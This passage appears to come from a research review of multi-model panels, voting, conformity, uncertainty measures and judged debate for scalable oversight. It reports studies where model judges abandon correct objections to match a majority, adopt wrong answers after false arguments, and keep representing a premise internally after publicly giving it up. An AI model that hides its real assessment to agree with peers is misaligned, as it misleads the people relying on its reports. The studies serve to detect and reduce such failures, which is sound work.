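The mixed panel's result conflicts less with the World Cup and jar studies than it seems to. Laddha and colleagues compared the panel with its strongest member, while Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared their groups mainly with the average of their members. In the jar study, the mixed groups also did worse than their strongest member.

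### Why the studies disagree

Whether discussion appears to improve answers can depend on what it is compared with. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback on questions about cultural norms. Their individual answers afterwards beat those of a single model answering once in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7 points on average. When the single model reviewed its own answer, they beat it in only 9 of the 21. Much of the 7-point gain may therefore have come from a second attempt, which doesn't require another model.

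Discussion can correct only the errors that voting leaves behind, so its benefit depends on the task. When Qwen did arithmetic, its mistakes were scattered over many different numbers, so five copies rarely agreed on the same wrong one. The vote was right 99% of the time, which meant discussion could correct very few answers but could make many wrong. Across 62 sets of questions, Zhu and colleagues found that models gave more varied starting answers on the harder sets and tended to gain more from discussion there. On individual questions, however, variety and gain were only very weakly correlated (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

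Stronger models may also make better use of what they read in a discussion. Yoa and colleagues tested two models on very hard mathematics problems, comparing a vote over seven answers with a two-round discussion among three agents. GPT-4.1-mini scored 79.8% alone, 84.7% with the vote and 86.4% with discussion. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model on these problems, scored 55.7% alone, 56.7% with the vote and 56.0% with discussion. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with discussion than with a vote on an easier set of problems. None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026.

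Discussion also uses more tokens, or fragments of text, than a vote, because each member has to read the others' responses and write a new one. GPT-4.1-mini used about 29,100 tokens per hard problem during discussion, compared with 11,700 for the vote. The tokens used in discussion would have been enough for about 18 separate answers instead of seven. Discussion can also erase the original split among members, which a vote leaves visible. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports such erasure in panels that check code.

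Yoa and colleagues reduced computation by starting a discussion only when a model seemed unsure. One model answers first, and the system checks the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the answer was right 85.5% of the time when the lowest of these probabilities was at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.5. If the model seems confident, the system returns its answer. Otherwise, it consults other agents one at a time until the model is confident or no agents remain. With GPT-4.1-mini, this method scored 86.6% on the hard problems, about the same as full discussion, with less than a tenth of the tokens.

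## Experiments on what discussion does to minority answers

Discussion can eliminate a panel's minority answers while barely changing its accuracy. Anyone who sees seven models split four to three has a reason to check the answer. If discussion makes the vote unanimous, that warning disappears even when the answer is still wrong.

### What a split vote reveals

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Yang Shu had seven models from seven providers judge whether each of 600 short programs was correct, without running it. Shu then checked every program against a full set of tests. Before any discussion, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs with a four-to-three vote and on 85.5% of the rest.

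*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) used the same seven judges on 3,241 programs and found a similar gap, 62% against 86%. However, only 199 of the panel's 569 errors came from four-to-three votes, because most votes weren't that close. Checking only those votes would miss most of the errors.

Shu also tried a quick check that ran each program on a fifth of its tests. When the vote was four to three, the check's result replaced one majority vote, so it could reverse the decision. This raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, although it used the check on only 16% of the programs. The partial tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so the panel was unnecessary here. Using the vote to choose what to check makes more sense when checks are expensive, as when a person has to review the code.

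Shared errors make both agreement and disagreement among judges less informative. Hossain and colleagues used panels of judges to compare AI systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons, they found a statistically significant winner when they treated the judges as independent, but not when they allowed for shared errors. Kohli found that disagreement within a panel was also a poor guide to which questions divide people.

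### How one round removes the split

After the first vote, the judges in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* had three rounds of discussion. In each round, every judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of each one's reasoning, all anonymous, and then voted again. The table covers the 291 programs for which all the judges gave readable verdicts in every round.

| Stage | Unanimous votes | Four-to-three votes | Accuracy of majority |
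|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | 10 programs | 91.8% |
| After round 1 | 95.2% | 2 programs | 92.4% |
| After round 2 | 98.6% | none | 92.4% |
| After round 3 | 99.3% | none | 92.4% |

Before discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds of discussion, it was wrong on 22, and all 22 votes were unanimous, so dissent no longer pointed to any of the errors. Replacing one judge's vote with the partial test result could correct two decisions before discussion but none afterwards.

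Of the judges who changed their verdicts, 96.3% joined the majority they had just seen, leaving out ties. One judge had correctly found a bug but withdrew its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." The share of verdicts each judge changed in the first round ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. A smaller experiment on 141 mathematics problems had a similar result. One round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and increased unanimous wrong verdicts from one to seven.

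The 291 programs are easier than the original 600, because Shu dropped a program whenever a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which happened mostly on contested programs. Of the 277 dropped in the first round, 31.1% had begun with a four-to-three vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Comparing all 600 programs before discussion with only the remaining ones afterwards would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. Following the same programs throughout avoids that mistake, but it does not show what discussion does to the hardest cases. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 first-round drops. Without it, unanimity on a six-judge panel still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round.

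### How much of the agreement is conformity

The judges might have agreed because they heard good arguments, followed the majority, or thought again. Shu separated these explanations by repeating the first round with different information. The table shows the results for 280 programs that had readable verdicts under every condition.

| What the judges received before voting again | Unanimous votes |
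|---|---|
| Nothing (the original vote) | 43.2% |
| Only an instruction to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Having the judges look again without any contact reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, and showing them each other's real verdicts without reasons reproduced 91.5%. Including the reasons added only 4.3 points, although longer excerpts might have been more persuasive. Most of the dissent would therefore have disappeared without social pressure, so conformity can't be the main explanation. But the judges did follow one another to some extent, since 89.5% of the changes they made after seeing random verdicts were towards the random majority.

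Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made a similar separation with five copies of GPT-4o. They took 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the copies had disagreed, for a total of 5,200 answers. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer even when it was alone. Of the answers that did not change when the copy was alone, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer when it saw the others' answers without reasoning. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Another 487 answers changed to another copy's answer only when the copy also saw the reasoning, which is closer to persuasion.

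| What was enough to change the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second look alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Others' answers and reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Answer changes that required seeing peers' reasoning were no more likely to be improvements than changes that required seeing only their answers. Of the models that kept a wrong answer on the second look, 49% had no peer with the right one. Where a right answer was available, models were more likely to adopt it (33%) than to abandon a right answer for a wrong one (24%), after adjusting for how many peers supported each model's original answer. Yielding to peers can therefore help if one of them is right.

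Arguments can also make models more likely to adopt a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on cases they selected because it seemed likely to give way. It adopted a peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87% of the time when the answer came with a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus adopted wrong answers less often, but false arguments raised their rates too. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) finds that groups of models gained more when members followed a majority whose answer was better than their own, and less when they followed one whose answer was worse.

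Whether a dissenter keeps its answer also depends on how much support it gets. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often went along with a unanimous group that gave an obviously wrong answer, but did so much less often if one other person disagreed with the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that one ally did not reduce conformity in small language models. Models with up to 4 billion parameters, facing seven peers, conformed to a wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no ally and 29.2% with one. The rate fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven peers were allies. Models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time without an ally, and less with each ally added.

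### When a correct minority can win

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* offers a mathematical account of when a correct minority can win over a panel. Each member has a private answer and makes a public statement. When the majority it sees disagrees with its private answer, it withholds its dissent and repeats the majority's answer with probability c. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Members that state their own view may reconsider when they see others dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. If almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of members who are right by

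1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if this is greater than 1, which requires c to be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, so c* is about 0.55. If members withhold dissent 30% of the time, the correct minority grows by 27% per round. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% per round and eventually disappears.

To estimate these rates, the researchers asked nine models for a public statement and, in a separate query, for an answer they told the models nobody would see. Each panel member had different clues, and only the combined clues revealed the right answer. Models withheld less when instructed to be honest and more when instructed to value cohesion. The further the withholding rate rose above c*, the less a panel gained from discussion. This pattern also appeared on two of three other benchmarks but was unclear on the third.

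When the researchers forced models to withhold all dissent, the gain almost vanished. Requiring them to voice dissent helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning helped more, because they then adopted the majority's answer in private less often. A private reply isn't necessarily what a model believes, but *Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that models that give in still represent their original premise internally. The next section covers this kind of evidence.

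Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from the physics of magnets to explain how a slight bias can take over a panel. In a magnet, each atom tends to line up with its neighbors, while heat makes the atoms point in random directions. In a panel, conformity does the aligning, and the heat corresponds to sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Score one option as +1 and the other as −1, and let m be the panel's average. In simplified form, the average in the next round is

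tanh((Km + b) / T),

where K is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of peers each member sees, b is the bias each member has on its own, T is the temperature, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. In a large panel, the behavior changes sharply when K/T passes 1. Suppose each member alone would choose option A 52.5% of the time, which means b/T is 0.05. If K/T is 0.5, the panel settles at about 55% for A. If K/T is 2, it ends at about 98%. In small panels the change is more gradual.

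Okawa tested this on choices with no right answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or choosing Jane or John for a management role. At low temperatures, panels of Llama 3.1 405B reached near-complete agreement on the biased choice within a few rounds. In a more realistic task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built stock portfolios, and at low temperatures they concentrated on American stocks and earned lower returns. Panels that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek were less one-sided than panels of a single model. A higher temperature also preserved disagreement, but dissent that comes from random sampling isn't based on reasons.

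### When to overturn a majority

A panel that keeps its minority answers still needs a way to tell which of them are right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Always siding with the lone model would have lowered the panel's accuracy by 19 percentage points.

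Overturning majorities improves accuracy only if the reversals correct more answers than they spoil. He and colleagues first had GPT-4o read each discussion and decide who was right. It reversed 164 majority votes, 70 of them correctly (42.7%) and 94 wrongly, and overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. GPT-4o was better than chance at finding correct minority answers, but it intervened too often.

The researchers then trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each discussion, including whether the lone model kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning. The classifier overturned a vote only when its confidence was high. It made 48 reversals, of which 39 were right (81.2%), and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Because it reversed so few votes, 136 of the 175 correct minority answers still lost. It worked best on school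 mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were right, and worst on common-sense questions, where two of five were wrong.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose a separate confidence threshold for each benchmark using the same questions they used for scoring. The gain was 1.1 points with the best single threshold for all six benchmarks. Eight of the classifier's features also came from GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, but the classifier still gained 1.4 points without them.

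He and colleagues' figures also suggest that a split vote is a weaker sign of error after discussion than before it. On WinoGrande, a benchmark with two options per question, the majority after discussion was right on 86% of the split votes and about 84% of the unanimous ones. In Shu's first votes on programs, by contrast, decisions made by narrow splits were much less reliable. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison doesn't directly test how discussion affects the link between splits and error.

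Discouraging conformity can also keep models from correcting their mistakes. Hao and colleagues predicted which 20% of answers were most likely to change under peer influence and told the models that gave them to think independently. Changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When the researchers used the answer key to select only models that had started out right, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the group most at risk. But no answer key is available when the panel is in use. The veto for fact-checking judges in *Cherry-pick Override*, described earlier, had a similar drawback.

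### Ways to keep minority answers

One remedy is to use a different model for each role. *Preserving Disagreement*, by Ariel Sela, describes simulated policy discussions in which three models argued for different options. Seven evaluators with assigned values, such as security or simplicity, then read the arguments and ranked the options separately. When one model played every role, the leading option in a child welfare case received an average of about 5.6 of the seven first choices. With a different small model for each evaluator, it received 4.5. In a housing case, the average fell from 4.5 to 3.4. Public housing won 23 of the 25 housing discussions that used a single model. When the evaluators used different models, rent control won 15 discussions, public housing won 12, deregulation won three, and five were tied.

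Some of this variety came from the models rather than the values they were supposed to represent. Three evaluators had the same instruction to prioritize security but behaved quite differently, and one often argued about performance instead. A stronger model assessed the evaluators' reasoning and found that both sides had argued from their assigned values in only about half of the expected conflicts. Mixing models prevents false consensus, but it can also produce disagreement that doesn't reflect any of the perspectives the user asked for.

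Using different models does not by itself preserve minority answers either. Shu's seven judges came from seven providers and still became nearly unanimous after one round. Sela's evaluators read the same arguments but never saw one another's rankings. In earlier versions of the system, they saw one another's criticisms, which made the false consensus worse. Some evaluators switched to an option that none of them had originally supported, apparently because nobody had criticized it. A single relevant counter-argument was enough to make small models abandon their positions.

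Another approach lets models discuss a problem and then decide individually. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones responding to fires and other disasters that changed unpredictably. The drones ran on the same language model but had different roles, such as medical or logistics. They contained 95.2% of severe disasters in time when they discussed the situation and then chose their destinations individually, compared with 67.9% when they had to vote on one destination for the whole team.

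Much of that difference comes from the task, because a team that sends every drone to one place can't respond to two fires. Even drones that chose at random reached 75.4%. The better comparisons are with drones that acted individually without discussion, which reached 84.3%, and with drones that discussed but all had the same role, which reached 89.2%. Discussion and different roles both helped, as long as each drone could still act on its own view. Performance was best with moderate disagreement and fell when the drones agreed completely or hardly at all. In a simplified simulation, random deviations usually made performance worse, so the benefit seems to come from having different priorities. Wu and Ito used models that are now old and call the study exploratory. Their result applies to teams that can divide their work, not to a panel that must choose one diagnosis.

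Developers can also control which members see one another's answers. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that decides after each round whose responses each model reads next. It chooses based on how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are, and also adjusts how randomly each model samples. The method improved accuracy and used fewer tokens than ordinary discussion. But the controller's reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so training requires questions with known answers and does not reward preserving a minority answer for its own sake.

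The simplest remedy is to record every member's independent answer before the discussion begins. The panel can still discuss and revise its answers, but the system uses the original votes to decide what to check. Shu recommends running the check before the models see one another's answers or even reconsider alone, because a second look was enough to remove most of the dissent. Before discussion, a rule that reversed four-to-three votes when the partial tests disagreed made only correct reversals and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. After discussion, it never applied. A rule that could overturn any majority still worked after discussion, but only one in three of its reversals was correct. Saving the first votes takes almost no extra work because the models have to produce them anyway. It also lets a reviewer see which members changed their answers and read the objections they made beforehand.

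## Conflicting hypotheses inside a single model

A single model can hold conflicting answers. Researchers look for them in repeated samples, in the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and in its internal activity. These methods can give different results. For example, a model might give the same answer every time while its internal activity still represents a premise behind a different answer.

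### Voting over samples

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over one model's samples in 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method can work even when most samples are wrong. If 30% of them give the right number and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the vote selects the right number, but it would select a wrong one if most of the wrong samples agreed.

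Wrong samples often agree on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. These are percentages of questions, so they don't show how much overall accuracy changed.

The strongest models make few errors for voting to correct. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five answers per question from eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test. Sampling several answers made no meaningful difference. With a single answer per question, five of the models were already right on at least 97% of 1,037 questions.

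### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" are the same answer in different words. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, describe the procedure:

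1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A second, smaller model checks whether each answer implies the others. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The spread is the entropy of the groups' shares: −Σ p(group) log₂ p(group).

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Canada four times and gets "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits, which suggests that the model is uncertain. The entropy would be 0 if all four answers named the same city, whether that was Ottawa, the correct answer, or Toronto.

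Models often repeat the same mistake. Li and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B answered reading-comprehension questions ten times each, about 12% of its wrong answers were identical every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers a model repeats with the same meaning are wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy separately on mistakes that a model repeated in all 15 samples and on mistakes that varied. They scored it by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more spread than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying mistakes and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. The low scores on repeated mistakes follow almost by definition, because a mistake that never varies has no spread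 to measure. More worryingly, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying mistakes than smaller ones but about as many repeated ones, so a larger share of their mistakes were ones that sampling can't detect.

How well semantic entropy works also depends on the type of question. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that it scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models learn many of these misconceptions from people and repeat them confidently.

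High agreement among a model's answers can be a poor reason to trust them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from several versions of GPT-4.1. When at least 80% of the full model's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, was wrong 28% of the time at that level of agreement. The models date from 2025 and the participants wrote their own prompts, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models. But in a rerun with a fixed prompt, Ding again found that the full model was more consistent than the small one but no more accurate.

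### What reasoning does to the spread

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of written reasoning by switching it on and off in two sizes of Qwen3. Each model answered every question eight times in each setting. The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

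Reasoning raised this figure on all five benchmarks for both model sizes. On competition mathematics, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. On GPQA it rose from 0.65 to 0.77, although both settings had the same four options to choose from. The increase persisted when Althoubi compared only questions on which both settings had produced at least two wrong samples.

Reasoning made the models' wrong answers more likely to agree with one another, but it also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. The two effects roughly cancel in voting. Across the eight models in the study, voting on mathematics problems achieved about a quarter of the improvement still available, whether or not the models reasoned.

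Spread among a model's answers is still a useful general warning of error. Averaged over the benchmarks, the entropy of eight answers scored 0.83 to 0.88 at separating wrong answers from right ones. Althoubi tried seven ways to give more weight to samples that seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

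A second model can help catch mistakes that sampling misses. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake in every sample, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. This doesn't contradict the much higher rates of shared errors in multiple-choice tests, which cover only questions that both models missed. The 9.6% figure also counts questions that the larger model got right. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect mistakes from a model's internal activity. For repeated mistakes by Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the classifier's score rose from 0.79 to 0.87 when it could also use the internal activity of a second model reading the answer.

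Developers can also train a model so that its mistakes vary more. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on several equivalent wordings of each correct answer, which made the models' answers differ more in meaning, mainly when they were wrong. On trivia questions, the score of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B. But ordinary fine-tuning with one wording per answer had already raised it to 0.80, so only part of the gain came from the variety of wordings.

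### Conflict in written reasoning

A model can also consider several answers within one sample. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models do this by writing something like a conversation between people with different views. They compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of passage in each piece of reasoning: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts of perspective and reconciliations. A passage counted as a conflict if it contradicted or corrected an earlier idea, as in "Wait, that can't be right". Gemini's conflict counts agreed well with a human rater's.

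After adjusting for length, conflicts were 29 percentage points more common in QwQ-32B's reasoning than in that of a chat model built on the same base model. Partway through a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 contradicted its earlier reasoning, writing that the compound was "cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene". The related chat model DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without contradicting itself and got it wrong.

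Kim and colleagues tested whether conversational language affects accuracy in a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to accompany expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and conflicts became more frequent. Pushing the pattern in the opposite direction reduced conflicts and lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Most of the gain was specific to this pattern, since strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one.

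In another experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters earned rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and conflicts became more common even though nothing rewarded them directly. Reconciliations hardly increased. Models first trained on dialogues between several characters also learned faster. After 40 training steps, a Qwen model that had started with dialogues reached 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for one that had started with monologues about the same problems.

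These experiments don't show that two hypotheses compete inside the network whenever two voices appear in the text. Steering altered the model's internal activity directly, so it could have improved the answers and increased the conflict independently. It also made the model check its work more often, and a statistical analysis attributed part of the improvement to such habits. The voices are Gemini's interpretation of the text. Gemini assigned about 73% of the words to the right speaker in transcripts of human debates with the names removed, but a model's reasoning has no list of speakers to check its assignments against.

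Words that sound like doubt may just reflect a problem's difficulty. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems. Having fewer of them predicted a correct answer with a score of 0.81, but adjusting for length lowered the score to 0.47, slightly below chance. The model is wrong more often on hard problems, and it also writes more on them, so it uses more of these words. The result covers only how often the words occur, so a particular objection could still affect the answer. One way to test this is to delete or reverse an objection and see whether the final answer changes.

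### Premises that survive a change of answer

*Silent Dissent* looks for conflict in a model's activity instead of its text. The study uses facts that take two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The model completes the statement alone and gets it right.
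2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. The model completes the statement again.
4. The researchers read its internal activity at the point where the second answer begins.

They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's activity is preparing it to say and ranks its entire vocabulary of at least 128,000 word fragments. They recorded how often the unstated middle step ranked in the top 100, in layers they had chosen beforehand, and subtracted the rate for a control, such as a country unrelated to the conversation. A result of 0.85 means the original middle step appeared in the top 100 85 percentage points more often than the control. The table covers only cases in which the model had adopted its peers' wrong answer.

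| Model | Model's first answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The researchers hid the first answer because a model that can see "Madrid" might infer "Spain" from it. With the answer hidden, all four models still represented the original step, so they could work it out from the question. Hiding the answer also changed how often the models gave in, so the two columns cover somewhat different cases.

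*Silent Dissent* cautions that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. A model might compute "Spain" automatically on reading the question, without using it to assess the answer "Rome". The paper therefore does not resolve Konigsberg's doubt about whether language models have beliefs at all.

In models that had given in, the researchers strengthened the activity corresponding to the premise to see whether the premise could still affect the answer. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened the activity for an unrelated entity instead. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The method had no effect on Gemma or Llama, although the premise was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model. The researchers chose the strength after seeing the results, so these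 figures are less reliable than those in the table, for which they fixed the tests in advance.

A low reading doesn't show that a model has dropped its original premise. In a separate test, a coordinator told the models which answer to state, regardless of their own answers. The original middle step then scored 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero for the others. A model that only has to repeat an answer may never work out its own. This could also explain why Llama scored so low while its first answer was visible.

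Models that gave in to their peers also represented the middle step behind the peers' answer more often than the control. But this is an average over many cases, and the researchers did not test whether one model represented both steps at once. The evidence that a model still represents a premise it has abandoned is therefore stronger than the evidence that it weighs two premises against each other.

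Internal readings might help a developer notice when a panel's agreement is shallow, but they are not a better way to choose the panel's answer. The researchers also let three copies of each of four models discuss facts freely. After one round, the models' stated answers were right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Answers chosen from their internal activity were right 69% to 79% of the time, and were no more accurate than the stated answers for any of the four models.

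### How training narrows answers

Training to give one correct answer encourages a model to repeat whichever answer is likeliest. Take the patient with the bloody cough again, and suppose that exactly one diagnosis is right, with a probability of 0.4 for tuberculosis and 0.3 each for pneumonia and bronchitis. A model that earns one point for a correct diagnosis averages 0.4 points if it always answers "tuberculosis". If it names each diagnosis as often as its probability warrants, it averages

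0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34.

The reward therefore favors repeating "tuberculosis" even though that answer is more likely wrong than right. Puri and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Wu and Choi and by Yue and colleagues, which found that such training improved a model's single answers but narrowed the range of answers it could reach.

To counter this, Puri and colleagues have the model give K different answers in one reply, each with a probability. The reward is

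number of correct answers − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where qᵢ is the stated probability of answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The first term encourages the model to include every answer that might be right, and the second penalizes poor calibration. If the model lists all three diagnoses with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its average penalty is 0.22. If it lists the same three but claims to be certain of tuberculosis, its average penalty is 0.40.

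The experiments used Qwen3-8B with K set to 3. The first figure in each table cell is for a model that was trained to give one answer with a confidence score and was run three separate times. The second is for the model trained to give three answers in one reply. For the trivia test, the researchers removed some of the text needed to answer.

| | Diagnosis | Trivia | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
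| Correct answers per set of three | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 1.38 |
| First answer correct | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
| Calibration error of first answer | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Tokens for three answers | 1,378 → 510 | 1,782 → 622 | 518 → 251 |

The newly trained model found more correct answers in all three tests and used less than half as many tokens, since it no longer repeated the same reasoning in each sample. One long reply can still take longer than three short ones produced in parallel. The ordinary model is still better for a user who will read only one diagnosis, because its first answer is more accurate.

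Calibration became worse on trivia because the model's probabilities tended to add up to 1. That makes sense only if the list is sure to include the right answer, and here it did less than 30% of the time. The user would need to see a fourth entry, "none of these", with most of the probability.

Asking for alternatives was not always enough without the new training. When Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses, it averaged only 0.49 correct ones. On trivia, the same request worked almost as well as the new training, with 0.23 correct answers per set compared with 0.27 for the new training.

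### Training on several responses per prompt

Narrowing can also start when a model learns from written examples, because developers usually show it only one response to each prompt. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, study the effect of keeping several. With N prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the measured training error is

V(prompts)/N + V(responses)/(NK),

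where V(prompts) is how much the error varies between prompts and V(responses) is how much it varies between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses reduce only the second term. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a new response, the best number of responses is

K = √(c × V(responses) / V(prompts)).

With c at 10, this gives about 3.3 responses per prompt for a set of programming problems, which have many valid solutions, and 1.1 for a set of dialogues. Using two responses per prompt instead of one lowered the error on unseen responses by 10.1% for the programming problems and 1.8% for the dialogues, as the formula would suggest.

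How developers choose which responses to keep matters as much as how many they keep. Random selection preserves the variety of the original pool. If developers keep only the responses that a reward model scores highest, one style or approach can crowd out the rest, and generating a larger pool makes this worse. When Amin and colleagues trained models on the highest-scoring responses, the models earned the highest rewards but gave the least varied answers.

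Models trained on several responses still give one answer per reply, so users have to sample repeatedly to see the alternatives. Puri and colleagues' multi-answer reward trains a model to put the alternatives in one reply, but it requires tasks with answers a program can check. Multi-response training also works for open-ended writing.

The benefit of varied responses may be modest. In a controlled test, training on one response to each prompt gave an error of 1.691. Training on four rewordings of each prompt, each with a different valid response, lowered the error to 1.616, but four rewordings with nearly identical responses lowered it to 1.630. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came without much variety in the responses.

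## Debate before a judge as a method of oversight

A person who oversees an AI system may be unable to check its answers because a program is too long or a subject too technical. Judged debate gives her a second AI system that argues against the first. Researchers call the wider problem of how people, or weaker models they trust, can supervise systems more capable than themselves "scalable oversight". The debaters never have to agree because a judge decides, whereas models that discuss a question on a panel produce the answer themselves.

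### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the method as a game:

1. Two AI debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

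Developers would train a model by rewarding it when it wins the game. The trained model could then answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

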